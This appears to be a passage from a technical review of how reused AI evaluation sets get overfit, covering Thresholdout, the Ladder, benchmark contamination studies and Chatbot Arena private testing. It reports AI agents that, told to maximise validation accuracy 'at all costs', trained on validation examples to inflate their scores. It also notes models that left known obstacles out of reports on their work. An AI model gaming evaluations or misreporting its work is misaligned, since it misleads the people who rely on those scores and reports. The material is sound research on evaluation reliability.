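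A short reply isn't necessarily differentially private, because even a yes-or-no answer could depend entirely on one test item, and a differentially private reply could be very long. Dwork and colleagues connect the two properties with a measure called *max-information*, which captures how much a reply can raise the probability that the evaluator holds any particular test set. An evaluator can then use both kinds of reply in one sequence and add up how much they reveal.

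### Thresholdout

Adding noise to every score would soon use up the protection. *Thresholdout*, the paper's main method, avoids this by giving the developer new information only when they need it. The developer can use a training set however they like, and the evaluator keeps a separate holdout. The evaluator chooses a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B, then follows these steps.

1. Add Laplace noise of scale 2σ to the threshold.
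2. When the developer submits a model, compute its score on the training set and its score on the holdout.
3. Add fresh noise of scale 4σ to the threshold, for this comparison only.
4. If the gap between the two scores is below the noisy threshold, reply with the training score.
5. If the gap is above it, reply with the holdout score plus noise of scale σ. Reduce the budget by one and draw new noise for the threshold.
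6. When the budget reaches zero, stop replying.

In the following example, the threshold is 4 percentage points, σ is 0.2 points and the budget is 10. The developer submits two versions of a model and asks how often each one misbehaves.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on the training set | 18.0% | 9.0% |
| Failure rate on the holdout | 19.1% | 17.2% |
| Gap | 1.1 points | 8.2 points |
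| Noisy threshold | 4.0 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 3.7 | 4.0 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 5.2 |
| Reply | 18.0% | 17.2 − 0.3 = 16.9% |
| Budget left | 10 | 9 |

For version A, the developer receives a number they could have calculated themselves and learns only that the holdout score is probably within about four points of it. Version B seemed to have halved the failure rate, but the improvement was almost entirely specific to the training set. The developer learns this from a reply that is close to the holdout score but too imprecise to reveal much about any one item.

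The noise in the threshold matters as much as the noise in the reply. If the threshold had no noise, a single item could determine which reply the developer received for a model with a gap very close to four points. By submitting many such models, a developer could gradually work out the holdout.

Replies that confirm the training score use very little of the budget. The number of holdout items needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the total number of questions, provided that few questions use much of the budget. With a large enough holdout of n items, Thresholdout can answer a number of questions exponential in n, as long as the developer overfits the training set fewer than about n² times.

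### An experiment with useless variables

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data, in an experiment inspired by Freedman's paradox. They generated 10,000 training rows and 10,000 holdout rows, each with 10,000 random variables and a label chosen by a coin flip. The variables had no connection with the label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data.

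Following a common strategy, the simulated analyst measured each variable's correlation with the label in the training set and then in the holdout. A variable passed if its correlation had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard error from zero in each. The analyst kept up to 500 of the passing variables, those with the strongest training correlations, and built a classifier in which each variable had one vote.

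With an ordinary holdout, the classifier with 500 variables scored above 63% accuracy on both the training set and the holdout, although its true accuracy was 50%. The results varied by less than half a percentage point across 100 repetitions of the experiment.

The size of the error in the majority-vote attack follows from simple arithmetic. About 500 of the 10,000 useless variables should pass both checks by luck, and their holdout correlations will average about 1.5 standard errors, or 0.015. The sum of 500 such votes will average about 0.34 standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and Φ(0.34) is about 63%.

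The analyst repeated the procedure with Thresholdout, using a threshold of 0.04 and a noise setting of 0.01. For a useless variable, the difference between the training and holdout correlations has a standard error of only about 0.014, so Thresholdout would usually return the training value. The holdout therefore had little influence on which variables the analyst chose and remained a fair test of the finished classifier. Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy, although the values it returned could be off by up to four points when the training and holdout scores were close.

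A method that never found anything would also avoid overfitting, so the researchers ran a second version in which 20 of the variables had a weak but real connection to the label. A vote among those 20 would be right about 61% of the time. With Thresholdout, the analyst still found a good classifier, and its reported accuracy was not inflated.

The researchers point out that two standard remedies would have failed here. Cross-validation repeatedly splits the data and the bootstrap repeatedly resamples it, but both would still use the same data to choose the variables and to test the classifier. Statisticians have corrections for this particular two-step procedure, but Thresholdout is useful because it does not require knowing the procedure.

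The experiment used a different kind of noise from the proof, and its settings were too loose for the proof's guarantee to apply. The results suggest that Thresholdout can stop a common kind of overfitting with 10,000 items, but a more determined analyst might still overfit to the holdout with those settings.

### Publishing only clear improvements

Thresholdout needs a training score to compare with the holdout score. Blum and Hardt designed a simpler method, the *Ladder*, for competitions in which the organiser sees only each contestant's answers. They noticed that a leaderboard only has to be accurate about the best submission so far, not about every submission.

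The organiser chooses a step size and compares each new model with the best published score. If the model is better by more than one step, the organiser publishes its score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise the organiser repeats that best score. Suppose the step is one percentage point and four successive models have failure rates of 20.3%, 19.6%, 18.4% and 17.5%. The contestant sees 20%, 20%, 18% and 18%, and cannot tell whether the second model was slightly better than the first or far worse.

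The Ladder hides most of the tiny score differences that the majority-vote attack exploits. It adds no noise, and its guarantee comes from the short description length of the published score history. A failure rate cannot fall below zero, so with one-point steps the published score can change only about 100 times, however many models the contestant submits. A list of the submissions that changed the score, with the new scores, describes the whole history.

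With the Ladder, for k submissions and n items, the error of the best published score is at most proportional to about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). If exact scores are published instead, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n). No method's error can grow more slowly than √(log(k)/n), even if the contestant chooses every model in advance. The Ladder avoids the n² limit on adaptive questions because it leaves most of them unanswered.

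A good step size is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it automatically. The organiser compares the new model with the current best item by item, and publishes a score only if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the paired differences. In the earlier example with 1,000 shared items and one answer per item, the step would be 1.79 points. Blum and Hardt describe this rule as a heuristic, because the standard error loses its usual meaning under adaptive reuse and the organiser applies the test many times.

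The automatic version performed well in two different tests. In the first, Blum and Hardt attacked a leaderboard based on 4,000 random labels. They changed the majority-vote attack to use only submissions that had set a new record. The final score was no more misleading than that of the luckiest random submission. Each record makes the next one harder to set by luck, so the number of records grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, and the attacker has few votes to combine.

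In the second test, they used the Ladder to recalculate the rankings from the Kaggle competition in which they had found little overfitting. The rankings hardly changed, and the few swaps among the top ten involved models whose scores were too close to separate statistically. The Ladder had therefore removed very little useful information. That competition used a single score. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* extends the Ladder to benchmarks with several scores, using an algorithm called the Frontier Ladder.

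### Replies of one bit

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) reduced the evaluator's reply to a single bit. After each submission, the developer learns only whether the model beat the best one so far. The evaluator sets limits in advance on the number of submissions and the number of improvements, and stops when the developer reaches either one.

Their main example allows 50 submissions and seven improvements on 5,000 items. The first model always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. By the time the developer reaches improvement number j, the replies have revealed only which of the other 49 submissions were the remaining j − 1 improvements. The number of possible histories is therefore

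N = (49 choose j − 1).

Each history leads to one particular model, which would have been the same whatever items the evaluator had drawn. Hoeffding's inequality applies to each of these models, and the union bound covers all of them. If the evaluator divides a 5% chance of error equally among the seven improvements, the guaranteed margin is

√( ln(2N × 7/0.05) / (2 × 5,000) ).

| Improvement | Possible histories | Guaranteed margin |
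|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 2 | 49 | 3.1 points |
| 3 | 1,176 | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 18,424 | 3.9 points |
| 5 | 211,876 | 4.2 points |
| 6 | about 1.9 million | 4.5 points |
| 7 | about 14 million | 4.7 points |

With 95% probability, all seven scores are within these margins of their true values. If the developer had chosen a single model in advance, the margin would have been 1.9 points. Fifty rounds of adaptive development make the margin about two and a half times as wide, a modest increase for a guarantee that holds whatever the developer does with the replies.

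The margins are still wide for many practical purposes. The evaluator would need a difference of about seven points to show that the seventh model is better than the first by comparing their intervals, so the four-point improvement in the opening example would not be enough. Reducing the last margin to 2.4 points would take about 19,600 items.

Scores near 0% or 100% vary less by chance, and Bertran and colleagues use this to narrow the intervals. On CIFAR-10, where the last model was about 94% accurate, the interval shrank from 4.7 points on either side to 2.5 below and 2.0 above. The same calculation would apply to a safety test with a 6% failure rate, so the method should work best for models that rarely misbehave.

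The evaluator must fix both limits in advance. The guarantee no longer holds if the evaluator waits to see that the developer made only three improvements, then calculates the margin as though three had been the limit. The evaluator must also keep the scores secret until the developer has finished, because an exact score would reveal far more than one bit.

### The cost of a guarantee

Thresholdout's theoretical guarantee is much weaker at realistic holdout sizes than its formula might suggest. Suppose a developer wants to ask 1,000 questions with a budget of 10, and wants every answer to be within five points with 95% probability. The explicit bound given by Dwork and colleagues then requires a holdout of about 69 million items. Writing a new test set for each question would take only about 2.1 million items in total. With this bound, Thresholdout needs fewer items than fresh test sets only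 if the developer asks more than about 32,000 questions.

The original Ladder's bound also requires a very large test set, about 1.65 million items to guarantee a three-point margin for 1,000 submissions. The one-bit version could give the same margin with about 22,500 items if it allowed only seven improvements. The difference comes mainly from the limit on improvements, since the original Ladder has to allow for a hundred or more changes to the published score.

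The proofs require these figures, but the methods may work with far fewer items. Thresholdout prevented overfitting in the experiment with a holdout of 10,000, and the Ladder withstood an attack with 4,000. An evaluator can reasonably use either method as a precaution at these sizes, but shouldn't describe the resulting scores as guaranteed.

Thresholdout's budget runs out fastest for the developers who most need an independent check. A developer who tunes a model heavily on the training set will see a large gap between the training and holdout scores, and each later version will probably have a similar gap. With a budget of 10, Thresholdout would stop after ten such versions. If several companies shared one holdout, one careless company could use up the budget for all of them.

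Evaluators can save part of the budget by looking for errors in only one direction. They usually worry about models that seem safer on the training set than they are. Dwork and colleagues describe a version of Thresholdout that responds only to gaps of that kind, so models that do unexpectedly well on the holdout do not use any of the budget. Once the budget is gone, evaluators still have to collect new items.

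Some developers will also dislike the limited feedback. Thresholdout may rank two models in the wrong order if they differ by less than the noise. The Ladder gives no score for a model that is worse than the current best, even if it is better in another way, such as speed. But developers may need less detail than they expect. When Bertran and colleagues gave an AI research agent one-bit replies instead of full scores, the models it found were at least as good on all eight tasks they tried.

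A more serious difficulty is that none of these methods protects a holdout whose items the developer can read. Safety researchers usually want to read the conversations in which a model misbehaved, and those conversations reveal the test items, however much noise is added to the score.

### A public practice set

Thresholdout also needs a second dataset to compare with the holdout. The developer cannot use the language model's training data for this, because a failure rate on internet text would not be comparable with a failure rate on 10,000 scenarios about deception.

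A public practice set could fill this role. The evaluator would write all the scenarios together, publish a random subset and keep the rest as the holdout. Developers could read the practice scenarios, study their models' failures on them and even train on them. The evaluator would use Thresholdout to check whether each model's practice score also held on the hidden scenarios.

Dwork and colleagues note that their proof works with any source of estimates, so even a developer's own forecast of the score could replace the practice set. Poor estimates use up the budget sooner because the gap exceeds the threshold more often, but they do not make the replies less accurate while the budget lasts.

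This is a reason to make the practice set reasonably large. Suppose a model that nobody has tuned on the practice set has a true failure rate of 20%, the holdout has 10,000 items and the threshold is four points. With 1,000 practice items, the gap would exceed the threshold by chance in about one in 400 submissions, ignoring the noise. With 200 practice items, this would happen in about one in six. A budget of 10 would then last only about 60 submissions, even if the developer never overfitted.

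### What the guarantees cover

All of these methods protect conclusions about the population of items, and they assume that the evaluator drew each item from it independently. Tests built from templates don't meet this assumption. If the 5,000 items were 20 versions of each of 250 templates, the one-bit method's margin at the seventh improvement could be as wide as 21 points instead of 4.7.

Limiting the replies also does nothing about contamination, as Bertran and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest testing on data collected after the model's training ended.

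Even a perfectly protected score may give little indication of how a model behaves in real use. Suppose every scenario in a test is a short written dilemma set in an office, and an evaluator using the Ladder correctly finds that a new model's failure rate has fallen from 20% to 10%. The model could still deceive users as often as before when it spends several days writing software for them. New office dilemmas would confirm the improvement, because they come from the same item population. The evaluator would need different kinds of scenario to find the problem, and neither Thresholdout nor the Ladder can help choose them.

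## How much reused AI benchmarks overfit in practice

Most well-known benchmarks, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, have never had this kind of protection, but studies of how researchers use them have found far less overfitting than the theory allows. Some distortions in language model results have been larger, though often because of contamination or selective publication.

### Two rebuilt image benchmarks

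Recht and colleagues found that scores also fell on their new CIFAR-10 images, by 3 to 15 percentage points. The best models usually lost the least, although later models should have lost the most if adaptive overfitting were the main cause. The top CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method without a neural network fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Across all the models, each extra point on the original test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new test for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

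The order of the models also hardly changed. A *false winner* is a model that ranks first on the reused items but not on fresh ones. ImageNet had one, since the top model fell to third place and the fourth-place model rose to first. But both models scored 72.2% on the new images, so choosing the false winner would have lowered accuracy very little, if at all.

The size of the ImageNet drop depended heavily on how Recht and colleagues chose the new images. They asked annotators whether each candidate image showed the object named on its label, and used the share who said yes to measure how clear the image was. When they matched the new images to the old ones on this measure, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points. When they used only images that at least 70% of annotators had accepted, it fell by 3.2 points, and with the clearest images it rose by 2.1 points.

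In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that even the matched images were harder than they seemed. Only about ten annotators had rated each image, so the ratings were noisy. The new images came from a pool that was less clear on average than ImageNet, so a high rating in that pool was more likely to be luck. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping each coin in a pile of fair coins ten times and keeping those that land heads every time. These coins look rigged, but they would land heads only about half the time if flipped again.

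This is another case of the winner's curse, and rechecking the same ratings could not have revealed it. When Engstrom and colleagues collected new ratings from 40 annotators per image, an average of 80.7% accepted the new images and 85.2% accepted the old ones. They estimated that this difference explained 8.1 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy. The remaining 3.6 points (± 1.5) could come from adaptive overfitting or from some other difference between the images.

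The rebuilt tests therefore don't exclude the possibility that reuse inflated every model's score by about the same amount, since that would not have changed the ranking or made later models lose more. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and note that ruling it out would probably require new items from exactly the same population as the old ones.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

In Kaggle's machine learning competitions, the organiser usually splits the test items at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout the competition, but their private scores only after it ends. Since both parts come from the same population, public scores that are consistently higher than private scores are a sign of adaptive overfitting.

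*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by simple accuracy, the largest of which had 35,247 submissions. In most of these, the average difference between the two scores was within two points and was about as likely to favour the private score as the public one. This is evidence against a constant inflation of scores that the rebuilt image tests could have missed, at least over the length of a single competition.

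Five competitions had larger gaps, and all five had unusual test sets. One did not split its items randomly. Another had only 90 public items, and two had private sets of 100 and 209 items. The fifth had about 4,000 items, but they were brain recordings from only seven people, so they provided far less information than 4,000 independent items would. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that a test needs at least 10,000 items for reasonable protection against adaptive overfitting. Many safety tests are much smaller, including *Pressure Reveals Character*, which has 904 scenarios.

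A closer look revealed some signs of overfitting. In the four largest accuracy competitions, gaps between public and private scores were often larger than a simple model of chance would predict. These gaps were most unusual among the top 10% of submissions and least unusual among teams' first submissions, as we would expect if feedback had caused them. However, similar submissions can produce the same pattern without overfitting, and the gaps among the top submissions were usually about a point or less.

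Roelofs and colleagues compared scores instead of rankings because chance alone can reorder contestants when many have nearly equal scores. A large change in rank therefore does not necessarily mean that anyone overfitted.

### Tuning on the test set deliberately

Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect directly by using the test set to choose model settings, which textbooks forbid. They took eight model designs for each of five benchmarks and trained each design with 30 random combinations of settings, such as how quickly the model learns. They then compared the test score of the combination that did best on separate validation data with that of the combination that did best on the test set. They repeated this 30 times with new random splits of the data, training 36,000 models in total.

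| Benchmark | Average gain from tuning on the test set, in points | Share of searches with no gain | Change in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.08 to 0.18 | 48% | none |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 0.72 to 1.56 | 41% | none |
| CoLA (grammar) | 0.20 to 0.85 | 20% | one neighbouring pair |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 0.99 to 1.58 | 13% | one neighbouring pair |
| RTE (logical implication) | 1.26 to 2.81 | 26% | none |

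The gains were statistically significant for all 40 combinations of design and benchmark, but small. The average gain was smaller than the normal variation between runs in 20 of 24 cases on CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D and MRPC, and in 15 of 16 cases on the other two benchmarks.

Comparing the gains to the variation between runs makes them seem less harmful than they are. That variation averages out over many runs because it can raise or lower a score, but tuning on the test set can only raise the test score, so averaging over more searches would not remove the bias.

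The gains were still smaller than chance alone could have produced. RTE had about 509 test items in each split. If the 30 models in a search had been equally good and had made unrelated errors, choosing the best would have raised its score by about four points, but the average gain was always less than three.

The rankings stayed the same because every design gained a similar amount. The gains would be uneven if only some developers tuned on the test set. On MRPC, DeBERTa scored 86.2% and RoBERTa 86.0% when Fregonara and colleagues tuned both on validation data. Tuning on the test set raised RoBERTa to 87.1%, so a developer who did this only for RoBERTa would have wrongly put it ahead of DeBERTa by 0.9 points.

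Random search is also a mild form of reuse because, unlike a developer, it does not use one score to decide what to try next. Fregonara and colleagues note that more adaptive methods could overfit more, and that their experiment measures the effect of one search, not of years of reuse by a whole field.

### Strategies that fit in a short prompt

AI agents can run many more experiments than a human researcher, which gives them more chances to overfit. Bertran and colleagues gave agents eight machine learning tasks, from predicting incomes to training a small language model. After each attempt, an agent could see its score on the validation data, but not the data itself. Some agents made several hundred attempts, and their validation scores still stayed close to their scores on a separate holdout.

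The researchers then tested whether the agents' strategies were general or specific to the validation data. Another agent summarised each strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh agent tried to reproduce the result using only this summary and the training data. It matched the original score to within 5%, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints, each a new best score. Fresh agents without a summary did only about as well as the original agents had on their first attempt, so the summaries contained useful information.

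In the language model task, the best strategy involved about 30 choices that differed from the defaults. A 16-token summary of the strategy was enough to reproduce its performance, but an 8-token summary was not, because it left out important details such as how much text the model should process at each training step.

A short summary can contain little information about individual validation items, so a strategy that still works after being compressed into one probably does not depend on those items. The formal guarantee is much weaker than this evidence suggests. With 5,000 validation items and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound for a 32-token summary allows an error of about 20 points, and it applies only to the reproduced model. The small gap between validation and holdout scores is therefore more persuasive than the bound.

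In a second experiment, the researchers tried to make the agents overfit. They told the agents to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs", gave them full access to the validation examples, and made some tasks easier to exploit by using less data or adding wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. Fresh agents with 128-token summaries failed to reproduce the original validation score at every one of those 38 checkpoints and at six of the other 64, so the method can detect overfitting but sometimes gives false alarms.

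The agents often produced these gains by training on the validation examples, which is contamination. The experiment therefore does not show that 37% of checkpoints would overfit if agents received only scores. In the first experiment, agents did receive only scores, and the researchers saw no overfitting. Hiding the items seems to have mattered more than limiting the number of attempts.

### Why the overfitting is usually small

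Bertran and colleagues review several explanations for these results. One, from Mania and colleagues, is that the models researchers test are very similar. Suppose two models are each 90% accurate and are tested on 10,000 items. If their errors are unrelated, exactly one of them will be right on about 18% of items, and the standard error of the difference between their scores is 0.42 points. If exactly one is right on only 4% of items, the standard error is 0.2 points. Chance therefore has less effect on the result when researchers choose between similar models.

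This explanation fits the evidence well. Recht and colleagues found that many of the neural networks they tested made the same errors on CIFAR-10. In Fregonara and colleagues' experiment, when tuning on the test set brought no gain, the reason was almost always that the same settings had also scored best on the validation data. If the explanation is correct, overfitting should be greater when developers test very different systems or make changes that affect different items.

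Another explanation, based on work by Arora and Zhang, is that successful strategies are simple enough to describe briefly. If so, gains that depend on a long list of details about the test set should disappear on fresh items. The agents' attempts to exploit the validation data support this, although the researchers set up that experiment to make such gains easy to find.

Feldman and colleagues point to the number of possible answers. In the majority-vote attack on a yes-or-no test, a contestant can turn a bad classifier into a good one by reversing its answers. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, knowing that an answer is wrong still leaves 999 possibilities. If this explanation is right, yes-or-no tests should be the easiest to overfit. The random search experiments do not clearly support this. MRPC has two possible answers and MNIST-1D has ten, but random search gained roughly 1 to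 1.5 points on both when each had about 750 test items. Random search is a weak test of the explanation, though, because it does not try to work out the hidden answers.

Researchers may also use feedback less effectively than an attacker would. Zrnic and Hardt study analysts who give more weight to recent results or stay close to their starting point, and so never combine every past score as the majority-vote attack does. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers may follow something like the Ladder without meaning to, by building only on clear improvements. If these explanations are right, an analyst who remembers and uses every small difference should overfit more. But Bertran and colleagues' agents logged all their results and still did not overfit, so limited memory cannot be the whole explanation.

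These explanations all depend on how developers work and what kind of test they use, so a new benchmark may not resist overfitting as well as CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

### Fresh arithmetic problems for language models

People worry about contamination more with language models than they did with earlier image classifiers. GSM8k is a public collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that developers used for years to measure reasoning. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from a language model. They called this set GSM1k.

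They took unusual care to match the difficulty of the two tests. People solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. When annotators saw four old problems and one new one, they identified the new one 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8k also did about equally well on both tests. If the new problems had been much harder, those models should have done worse on them too.

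Some newer models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse, which is stronger evidence of overfitting than one model's poor result. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems. Even models with large drops could solve many of the new problems. Phi-2, for example, dropped 6 points but still solved more than half.

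Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8k test. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has seen in training. Models that assigned the test a higher probability tended to have larger drops in accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.36, so contamination seems to explain part of the drops.

Training on the test problems does not fully explain the drops. Two versions of Mixtral had similar drops, although one assigned the test text the lowest probability of any model and the other the highest. The Llemma models' training data included a few GSM8k problems, but the models showed little overfitting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have chosen the final version of a model by its GSM8k score, which would be adaptive overfitting. Developers may also have collected training problems that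 resembled GSM8k. Those problems could teach a model real skills that might not carry over fully to problems written by different people.

The GSM1k results are therefore evidence of contamination, probably mixed with adaptive overfitting in proportions nobody has measured. They also cover only models from 2024. The small drops among leading models do not show that their training data was clean. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that these models had learned enough arithmetic to solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones. They also cite Srivastava and colleagues, who rewrote problems from the harder MATH benchmark with new numbers and found signs of contamination even in leading models. A strong model may therefore have memorised answers to MATH even if its score barely drops on GSM1k.

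### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people enter a question, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It combines the votes into a score for each model, much as chess ratings combine the results of games. Users keep asking new questions, so a model cannot simply memorise a fixed test. But developers could test several private versions of a model there and publish only one.

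Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, identified 27 private models that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Singh and colleagues argue that publishing only the best of many versions inflates its score. This inflation comes from selecting among submissions, so it would happen even if every vote concerned a new question.

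*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes submitting two identical copies of a model to LMArena's leaderboard without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise.

Both points are correct. The intervals extended about 20 points on either side, which implies a standard error of about 10 points for each score. A 17-point difference between identical models is therefore unremarkable, but a developer who can choose among many such scores benefits from the noise. The best of 27 identical models would typically score about 20 points too high.

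In practice, developers test versions that differ, so private testing also helps them find a better model. Suppose the versions' true scores and the noise each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-scoring of 27 versions would then appear about 28 points better than average, with about 14 of those points real and the other 14 due to luck.

Much of the disagreement between Singh and colleagues and LMArena is about the size of these two parts. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of models and reported large gains from testing more versions, but their figures are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that the simulation assumed an arbitrary amount of variation between models. It estimated a gain of about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation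 for identical models gives about 14 points, so LMArena's figure is plausible for the part due to luck.

LMArena adds that the bias disappears as people cast new votes after a model's release. It does, but gradually if the score still includes the votes that helped select the model. After 3,000 new votes, half of an 11-point bias would remain. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena planned to mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. Publishing a score based only on the new votes would remove the bias immediately, as new cases and controls do in a genetic confirmation study.

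Singh and colleagues also argue that companies with more models on the site receive more of its users' questions, which they can use for training. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a separate test designed to resemble the Arena. The same data had limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not apply to the real leaderboard. If the training data did not include the test questions, the gain came from the model adapting to the item population. Such a gain could carry over to new Arena questions but still be a poor measure of how useful the model is elsewhere.

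Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena depends on the leaderboard's reputation. Choosing the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate performance, whichever side's account is right, but how much this affects the published rankings depends on private results that outsiders cannot see.

### Rankings and absolute failure rates

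Most of the reassuring evidence concerns rankings, or differences between models, and a ranking can be right even when the scores are badly wrong. The best CIFAR-10 model ranked first on both the old and the new images, but its error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%. Someone could have used the old test to pick the most accurate model, but it would have misled anyone who needed an error rate below 2%. Harder images probably caused most of the increase, though reusing a test can also make scores misleading while leaving the ranking correct.

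Suppose reuse lowers a model's measured failure rate by an amount b. For two models,

measured difference = true difference − (b1 − b2) + noise.

If b1 and b2 both equal b, they cancel, and the comparison is as good as it would be without reuse. But each model's failure rate is still too low by b. Errors in METR's human completion times can affect time horizons in a similar way.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list three conditions for treating a benchmark score as an estimate of a model's true error rate. The items must be independent of the models, drawn independently from one population, and numerous enough. Tuning on the test set violates the first condition. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that anyone using scores to choose a model for deployment also needs evidence that the scores reflect the consequences of that choice. A safety test that counts every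 failure equally could rank two models correctly by failure rate and still favour the one whose failures do more harm.

Rankings are enough for some decisions. A company that will deploy one of two models regardless only needs to know which is safer. Even then, the studies of image benchmarks may be too encouraging, because the ImageNet models ranged from about 21% to 83% accuracy. A ranking across such a wide range can be very stable without showing which of two similar models is better. The pairs that changed places in Fregonara and colleagues' experiment differed by only 0.30 and 0.14 points, and successive versions of a safety-trained model may have similarly close scores.

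Deciding whether a model is safe enough depends on its absolute failure rate, and a small bias in that rate matters more when failures are rare. In the earlier example, choosing the best of 20 versions tested on 1,000 items made a failure rate of 18% look about one-eighth lower than it was. If all 20 versions had a true failure rate of 1%, the best would typically fail on about five of the 1,000 items, giving a measured rate of 0.5%, half the true rate.

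If every company chose among 20 versions in this way, the ranking of their models might hardly change, but their reported failure rates would all be about half the true rates. The models would usually pass a rule that allowed release below a 0.7% failure rate, even though each would typically fail about ten of 1,000 fresh items, or 1%.

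## Benchmarks that report several scores

Most of the evidence on overfitting comes from benchmarks that rank models by a single score, but safety reports contain many scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate results for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), prompt injection, hallucinations, deception and several other kinds of behaviour. According to *Overview: Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic's behavioural audit of that model used about 30 measures.

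These scores often move in different directions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on an external test of prompt injection but had regressed slightly on overall misaligned behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when reporting their work. The best model therefore depends on how much each behaviour matters to the person choosing.

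*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that reporting several scores can make a test set much easier to overfit, even if the evaluator hides the items and reports only the best scores so far.

### Many ways to be best

A *weighting* gives each criterion a share of the overall score. The shares cannot be negative and must add up to 1. If a model has failure rates r1 to rd on d criteria, its overall failure rate under the weighting w1 to wd is

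w1 r1 + w2 r2 + … + wd rd.

Suppose model A deceives users in 10% of scenarios and refuses 30% of harmless requests, while model B deceives users in 20% and refuses 10%. With equal weights, B has the better (lower) average, at 15% to A's 20%. If deception gets 80% of the weight, A has the better average, at 14% to B's 18%.

Some leaderboards let people choose the weighting. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) presents a prototype that lets users weight different types of prompt and see how the rankings change. The paper's analysis of LMArena's data found that rankings differed substantially between types of prompt.

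Combining the rankings instead of the scores creates other problems. Model A might beat B on two criteria out of three, B beat C on two, and C beat A on two. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) note that natural ways of merging several rankings can give incoherent results like this, or results that change when someone adds another model. They argue that the worst cases are often artificial, and give conditions that rule them out. Allouah and Duchi avoid the problem by averaging scores.

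The Ladder relies on models rarely beating the previous best score by a clear margin. When a benchmark scores models on several criteria, a model that sets no record under one weighting of those criteria may set one under another.

*Frontier capacity* is the largest number of models that can each, in turn, become best by a fixed margin under some allowed weighting of the criteria. Allouah and Duchi give an example with three models and two criteria, which the table labels deception and needless refusals.

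| Model | Deception | Needless refusals | Weighting (deception, refusals) | Overall failure rate | Best earlier model under that weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 90% | any | – | – |
| Second | 40% | 40% | ½, ½ | 40% | 50% |
| Third | 90% | 10% | 0, 1 | 10% | 40% |

The second model leads by 10 points under equal weights, and the third leads by 30 points if only refusals count. The three models therefore form a sequence with a margin of 10 points. Hardly anyone would want to deploy the third model, but a leaderboard that allows every weighting must still report its score on refusals alone to anyone who asks.

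In general, a sequence has margin γ if every model after the first has some allowed weighting w for which

(earlier model's score under w) − (new model's score under w) ≥ γ

for all the earlier models. Frontier capacity is the length of the longest such sequence.

If every weighting is allowed, frontier capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. Allouah and Duchi prove this by placing the models' scores on a bowl-shaped surface. Choosing a weighting is like tilting the bowl, and the right tilt can make any point the lowest. Each extra criterion adds a dimension, which multiplies the number of well-separated points that fit on the surface. With 36 criteria, they constructed 4,096 sets of scores, each the best by about two percentage points under its own weighting.

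### How best scores reveal the test items

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a random classifier happens to do well on the hidden items. They submit a model with the second set of scores in the table, but make a small part of its behaviour depend on the classifier. The model's failure rates then rise or fall by up to two points, depending on how well the classifier does on those items. The model leads by 10 points under equal weights, so it is still the best model either way, and the evaluator has to publish its score. If the score is 39.2% instead of the expected 40%, the attacker learns that the classifier did well on the hidden items.

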